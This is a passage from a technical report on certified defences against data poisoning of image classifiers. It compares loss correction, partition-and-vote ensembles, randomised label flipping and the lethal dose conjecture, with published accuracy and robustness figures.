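These averages are better than the method would achieve with two classes. If every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "lorry", the labels still separate the classes perfectly, and the correction only has to rename them. But with two classes and half the labels wrong in each direction, the labels contain no information to recover. On two collections of film reviews with two classes, the corrected loss gave an average error of about 25% with 5% trusted data, compared with about 50% without correction.

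The correction also helped less when the wrong labels were spread more evenly. Hendrycks and colleagues labelled CIFAR-10 with a weak classifier that got 60% of the labels wrong. The correction lowered the error only from 28.3% to 26.9% with 1% trusted images, and from 25.9% to 19.2% with 10%.

### When the errors aren't random

Like confident learning, the correction assumes that every dog is equally likely to be mislabelled. In the earlier example, an attacker relabels 80 of the 100 huskies in a training set of 1,000 dogs, so a is only 0.08. Corrected training gives a husky a probability of 0.20 / 0.92 = 0.22 of being a dog, so the classifier still labels it "other".

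Training on the trusted images helps, but if every image counts equally, it takes 49 trusted huskies to raise that probability above 0.5. If a tenth of the trusted dogs are huskies, the operator needs 490 trusted dogs, about half as many as in the untrusted set. Loss correction also can't deal with designed images that have correct labels, since there are no flipped labels to correct.

Adversarial training instead prepares the model for deliberate errors. It alters the training examples as an attacker might, in this case by changing labels, and trains the model to do well despite the changes. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach published a version for label poisoning in 2025. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, warn that defences of this kind often rely on rules of thumb, and that some have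 failed once attackers adapted to them. The failures they cite all predate the 2025 method, so those cases don't show that it fails. But without a proof of robustness, an operator can't rule out that a new attack will succeed.

### Splitting the data and voting

A certified defence comes with such a proof. The bound for data filters described earlier limits average error, while the guarantees below apply to the classifier's answer for each image.

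Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use a vote like the one by date, but they split the training set by the content of each image:

1. The program adds up the pixel values of each image and uses the sum to assign the image to one of k parts. No other image affects this choice.
2. It trains a separate model on each part, with fixed random settings, so that the same images always produce the same model.
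3. All k models classify each new image, and the majority decides.

Each poisoned image that an attacker adds goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 50 models classify a photo and "dog" wins by 38 to 12, the attacker has to change at least 13 votes, and so add at least 13 images, to reach a 25–25 tie.

The guarantee also depends on which class wins a tie. Levine and Feizi give ties to the class with the lower number. If "dog" is class 0 and "other" is class 1, the tie produced by 13 changed votes still gives "dog", so the guarantee covers 13 added images. If the numbers are swapped, 13 changed votes are enough to make the answer "other", and the guarantee covers only 12 images. An operator who is more worried about missed dogs than false alarms should therefore give "dog" the lower number.

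Removing an image also counts as one change, but replacing one counts as two because the old and new images may belong to different parts.

The operator can use this guarantee without a clean copy of the data. If the models trained on the current data vote 38 to 12, and that data differs from the clean data by no more than 12 images, models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because the guarantee only rules out the poison as the cause. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the attacker's mark has no effect without poisoned training data.

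The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results. In the rows for flipped labels, they assumed that an attacker could change labels but not images. The program could then learn features from all the images without using their labels, and each model needed only the labels in its own part. "Poison covered" is the largest number of changes at which at least half of the test images are still guaranteed to be classified correctly. The times are for training all the models one after another on one graphics processor, and they exclude learning the shared features.

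| Data and attack | Models | Accuracy without poison | Accuracy of a single model | Poison covered | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, images added or removed | 50 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 9 (0.02%) | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, images added or removed | 250 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 5 (0.01%) | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10, images added or removed | 1,000 | 44.5% | 23.2% | none | 5 hours |
| CIFAR-10, labels flipped | 50 | 90.9% | 89.1% | 25 (0.05%) | 0.8 hours |
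| CIFAR-10, labels flipped | 1,000 | 89.0% | 75.8% | 392 (0.8%) | 5.5 hours |
| MNIST, images added or removed | 3,000 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 509 (0.8%) | 13.5 hours |
| MNIST, labels flipped | 3,000 | 93.9% | 57.7% | 645 (1.1%) | 8 hours |

The guarantee can never cover more than k/2 changes, so covering more poison takes more models, but each model then trains on fewer images. When Levine and Feizi trained 250 models on CIFAR-10 instead of 50, each had about 200 images instead of 1,000. The models made more mistakes, the votes were closer, and the guarantee covered only five poisoned images instead of nine.

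Voting can also lower accuracy substantially. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on all of CIFAR-10 reached 95%, compared with 70% for the 50 voting models. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes how to get stronger guarantees by using each image to train several models according to a fixed plan.

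These figures are calculated as if the attacker could choose a different set of poisoned images for each test image. A real attacker has to use one set against all of them, so nine poisoned images should do less damage than the guarantee allows for.

Even so, the method can't cover the larger attacks in this report's running example. After an attacker adds 2,500 mislabelled dog images, the training set has 12,500 images. To cover 2,500 changes, the operator needs at least 5,000 models, each trained on two or three images.

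### Randomising the labels

Rosenfeld and colleagues protect against flipped labels by adding random flips of their own. The idea is to train a huge number of classifiers, each on a copy of the training set in which the program has flipped every label with probability q, and to take the majority answer. A few flips by an attacker change the mixture of random copies only slightly, so they can't reverse a large majority. If p is the fraction of classifiers that agree with the majority, the answer can't change as long as the number of attacked labels is at most

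ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) × ln(q / (1 − q))).

With q = 0.1, a 99% majority doesn't guarantee that the prediction will withstand even one flipped label. With q = 0.4, it guarantees the prediction against 19, but that much noise usually makes the majority smaller. Rosenfeld and colleagues give a more exact calculation that guarantees predictions against about twice as many flips.

Guaranteeing a prediction against many flipped labels can require a majority so close to 100% that nobody could confirm it by training a sample of classifiers. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this problem by using a linear classifier on frozen features. Its score for a new image is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can calculate a lower limit for the majority without training any of the random copies. On most of their datasets, this took about as long as ordinary classification.

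Certified accuracy is the fraction of test images that a classifier is guaranteed to get right after up to a given number of changes to its training data. On Dogfish, certified accuracy was 81.3% for up to 23 flips among the 1,800 training labels (1.3% of them). With the same number of flips, an attacker could change an undefended classifier's answer for more than 99% of test images.

This attacker may choose different flips for every test image. The comparison therefore means that almost none of the undefended classifier's individual answers were safe from 23 flips, not that a single set of 23 flips would reduce its accuracy to below 1%. Certified accuracy on Dogfish stayed above 50% until the attacker could flip more than 5% of the training labels for each test image.

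Without an attack, the method was 94.5% accurate on the digits 1 and 7, compared with 99.1% for an undefended classifier. The table shows how the amount of added noise affects the guarantee. The undefended figures come from actual attacks, so a better attack might lower them further.

| Labels flipped, of 13,007 | Undefended, under attack | Certified, q = 0.3 | Certified, q = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
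| 1 | 99.0% | 94.0% | 78.6% |
| 100 (0.8%) | 91.6% | 89.2% | 75.4% |
| 500 (3.8%) | 46.7% | 74.7% | 70.0% |
| 1,000 (7.7%) | 15.0% | 57.3% | 65.6% |
| 2,000 (15.4%) | 0.7% | 40.9% | 59.5% |

Certified accuracy near 50% is little use with two classes of equal size, because a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% however the training data is poisoned. If the classes are "dog" and "other" and dogs are rare, always answering "other" scores even higher, so an operator should calculate certified accuracy for dogs separately.

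### Looking inside the models

Levine and Feizi's guarantee assumes that a single poisoned image can always change a model's vote. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2, so three changed votes produce a tie. If changing each vote takes 20 flipped labels, the attacker needs 60 flips rather than three.

The true number is hard to work out. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, a 2025 method called LabelCert was the first to calculate it exactly for neural networks, by treating a very wide network as a support vector machine, but it could handle only a few hundred training images.

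Mohgaonkar and colleagues made the calculation fast enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They showed that with a strong enough penalty on large model parameters, every training image gets the same weight regardless of its label. The score for a new photo is then a sum in which each training image counts for or against "dog" by an amount that depends on how similar it is to the photo.

Suppose four images labelled "dog" have similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 to the new photo, and two labelled "other" have similarities of 0.4 and 0.2. The score is 2.5 − 0.6 = 1.9, so the answer is "dog". An attacker lowers the score most by flipping the label of the 0.9 image, which brings it to 0.1. Flipping the 0.8 image as well brings it to −1.5. The answer therefore stays "dog" after any one flip, but two flips can change it.

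Splitting the data among many voting models can weaken a guarantee when the models are already robust. With a related type of model on CIFAR-10, the guarantee for the median test image covered 219 flipped training labels with ten models and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it fell from 356 with 12 models to 82 with 1,200.

Levine and Feizi's guarantees covered more poison than these do, with 392 flips on CIFAR-10 and 485 on MNIST. They used the same large numbers of models, though of a different kind. The new guarantees are exact only for infinitely wide networks and hold approximately for real ones.

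Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train each model on a small random sample of the training set and add noise to the sampled images, the labels or both. Most samples then contain few poisoned images, and the noise weakens their effect.

Adding noise to the labels improved the guarantee only on tasks with two classes, which is encouraging for a dog-versus-other classifier. On the digits 1 and 7, the method could guarantee some answers with up to 3.5% of the training set poisoned, assuming the attacker flipped labels and altered the pixels only slightly. Against a backdoor with 2% poison, certified accuracy was just over 45%, which is worse than always giving the same answer. The method also needs a lot of computation. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each set of digits and 1,000 for each set of CIFAR-10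 images.

### How much poison can a task bear?

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that no defence can withstand more than about N/n poisoned images in a training set of N, where n is the number of clean images the best possible training method needs to classify a photo correctly. If so, tasks that need fewer clean images could tolerate more poisoned ones.

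In a training set of 10,000 images, the limit is around 200 poisoned images if 50 clean images are enough to learn the task, and around 20 if the task takes 500. The conjecture doesn't specify a constant factor, so these numbers show only the approximate scale of the limit.

The reasoning is that with 200 poisoned images among 10,000, a random sample of 50 contains one on average. An operator who needs 50 images to learn anything can then no longer count on a clean sample. Wang and colleagues proved the rule in several simplified cases, including one where each class follows a normal distribution, but did not prove it for real photographs.

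If the conjecture is right, splitting the data and voting is close to the best possible defence. The operator can divide the 10,000 images into 200 parts of 50, just enough for each model to learn the task. If the models vote 160 to 40, the guarantee covers about 60 poisoned images, which is on the same scale as the limit of 200. Better guarantees would then require models that can learn from fewer images.

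Wang and colleagues tested this by changing only how they cropped, recoloured and otherwise varied the training images. On CIFAR-10, each model needed half as much data as before to reach the same accuracy, so they could train twice as many models, and the models' vote withstood about twice as much poison. On photographs of traffic signs, each model needed a quarter to a third as much data, and the vote withstood more than three times as much poison.

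In the easiest case that Wang and colleagues analysed, the features already separate the images perfectly by class, and labels are needed only to identify which group is which. With two classes, a few labels are enough, so the task can tolerate a large share of wrong labels.

Levine and Feizi came close to this case with the digits 1 and 7. Their program sorted the images into two groups by similarity, without using the labels, and then used a majority vote of all the labels to decide which group was which digit. Accuracy was 95.5%, and no attacker could lower it by flipping up to 5,952 of the 13,007 labels (45.8%). A dog-versus-other training set is unlikely to split so neatly, because the "other" images don't look alike.

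### Do pretrained features help?

Good features let a model learn from fewer labelled images, so they should also let a classifier withstand more poison. Levine and Feizi tested this on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 models, each trained on about 50 labelled images. Individual models trained from scratch were right 23% of the time, compared with 76% for models that used features learned in advance. For half of the test images, the models' vote was guaranteed to withstand 392 flipped labels with these features, but no poison at all when the models were trained from scratch.

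In those tests, however, the models with better features also faced a weaker attacker, who could flip labels but not add images. Levine and Feizi had to assume this because they learned the features from the training images, so an added image could have affected every model.

An operator can avoid this problem by downloading a clean pretrained network and freezing it, because an added image can't change the frozen features and so still affects only one vote. The guarantee should then cover nearly as many added images as flipped labels, though Levine and Feizi did not test this. It doesn't cover damage from a pretrained network that an attacker has already poisoned.

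Wang and colleagues provide some direct evidence that fixed features help against added images. Their voting models compared images by a standard description of edges and outlines, which no training image can alter. These models withstood much more poison than ordinary voting networks where low accuracy on clean data was acceptable.

The features can come from a network that was never trained to recognise the classes in question. For the Dogfish guarantee, Rosenfeld and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet after they had removed every image labelled as a dog or a fish.

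Pretrained features are unlikely to protect all dog images equally. The lethal dose conjecture applies to each test image separately, and some images take more examples to learn than others. If a model needs ten times as many examples to tell a husky from a wolf as to recognise a poodle, an attacker should need only about a tenth as many poisoned images to make it misclassify the husky as to make it misclassify the poodle.
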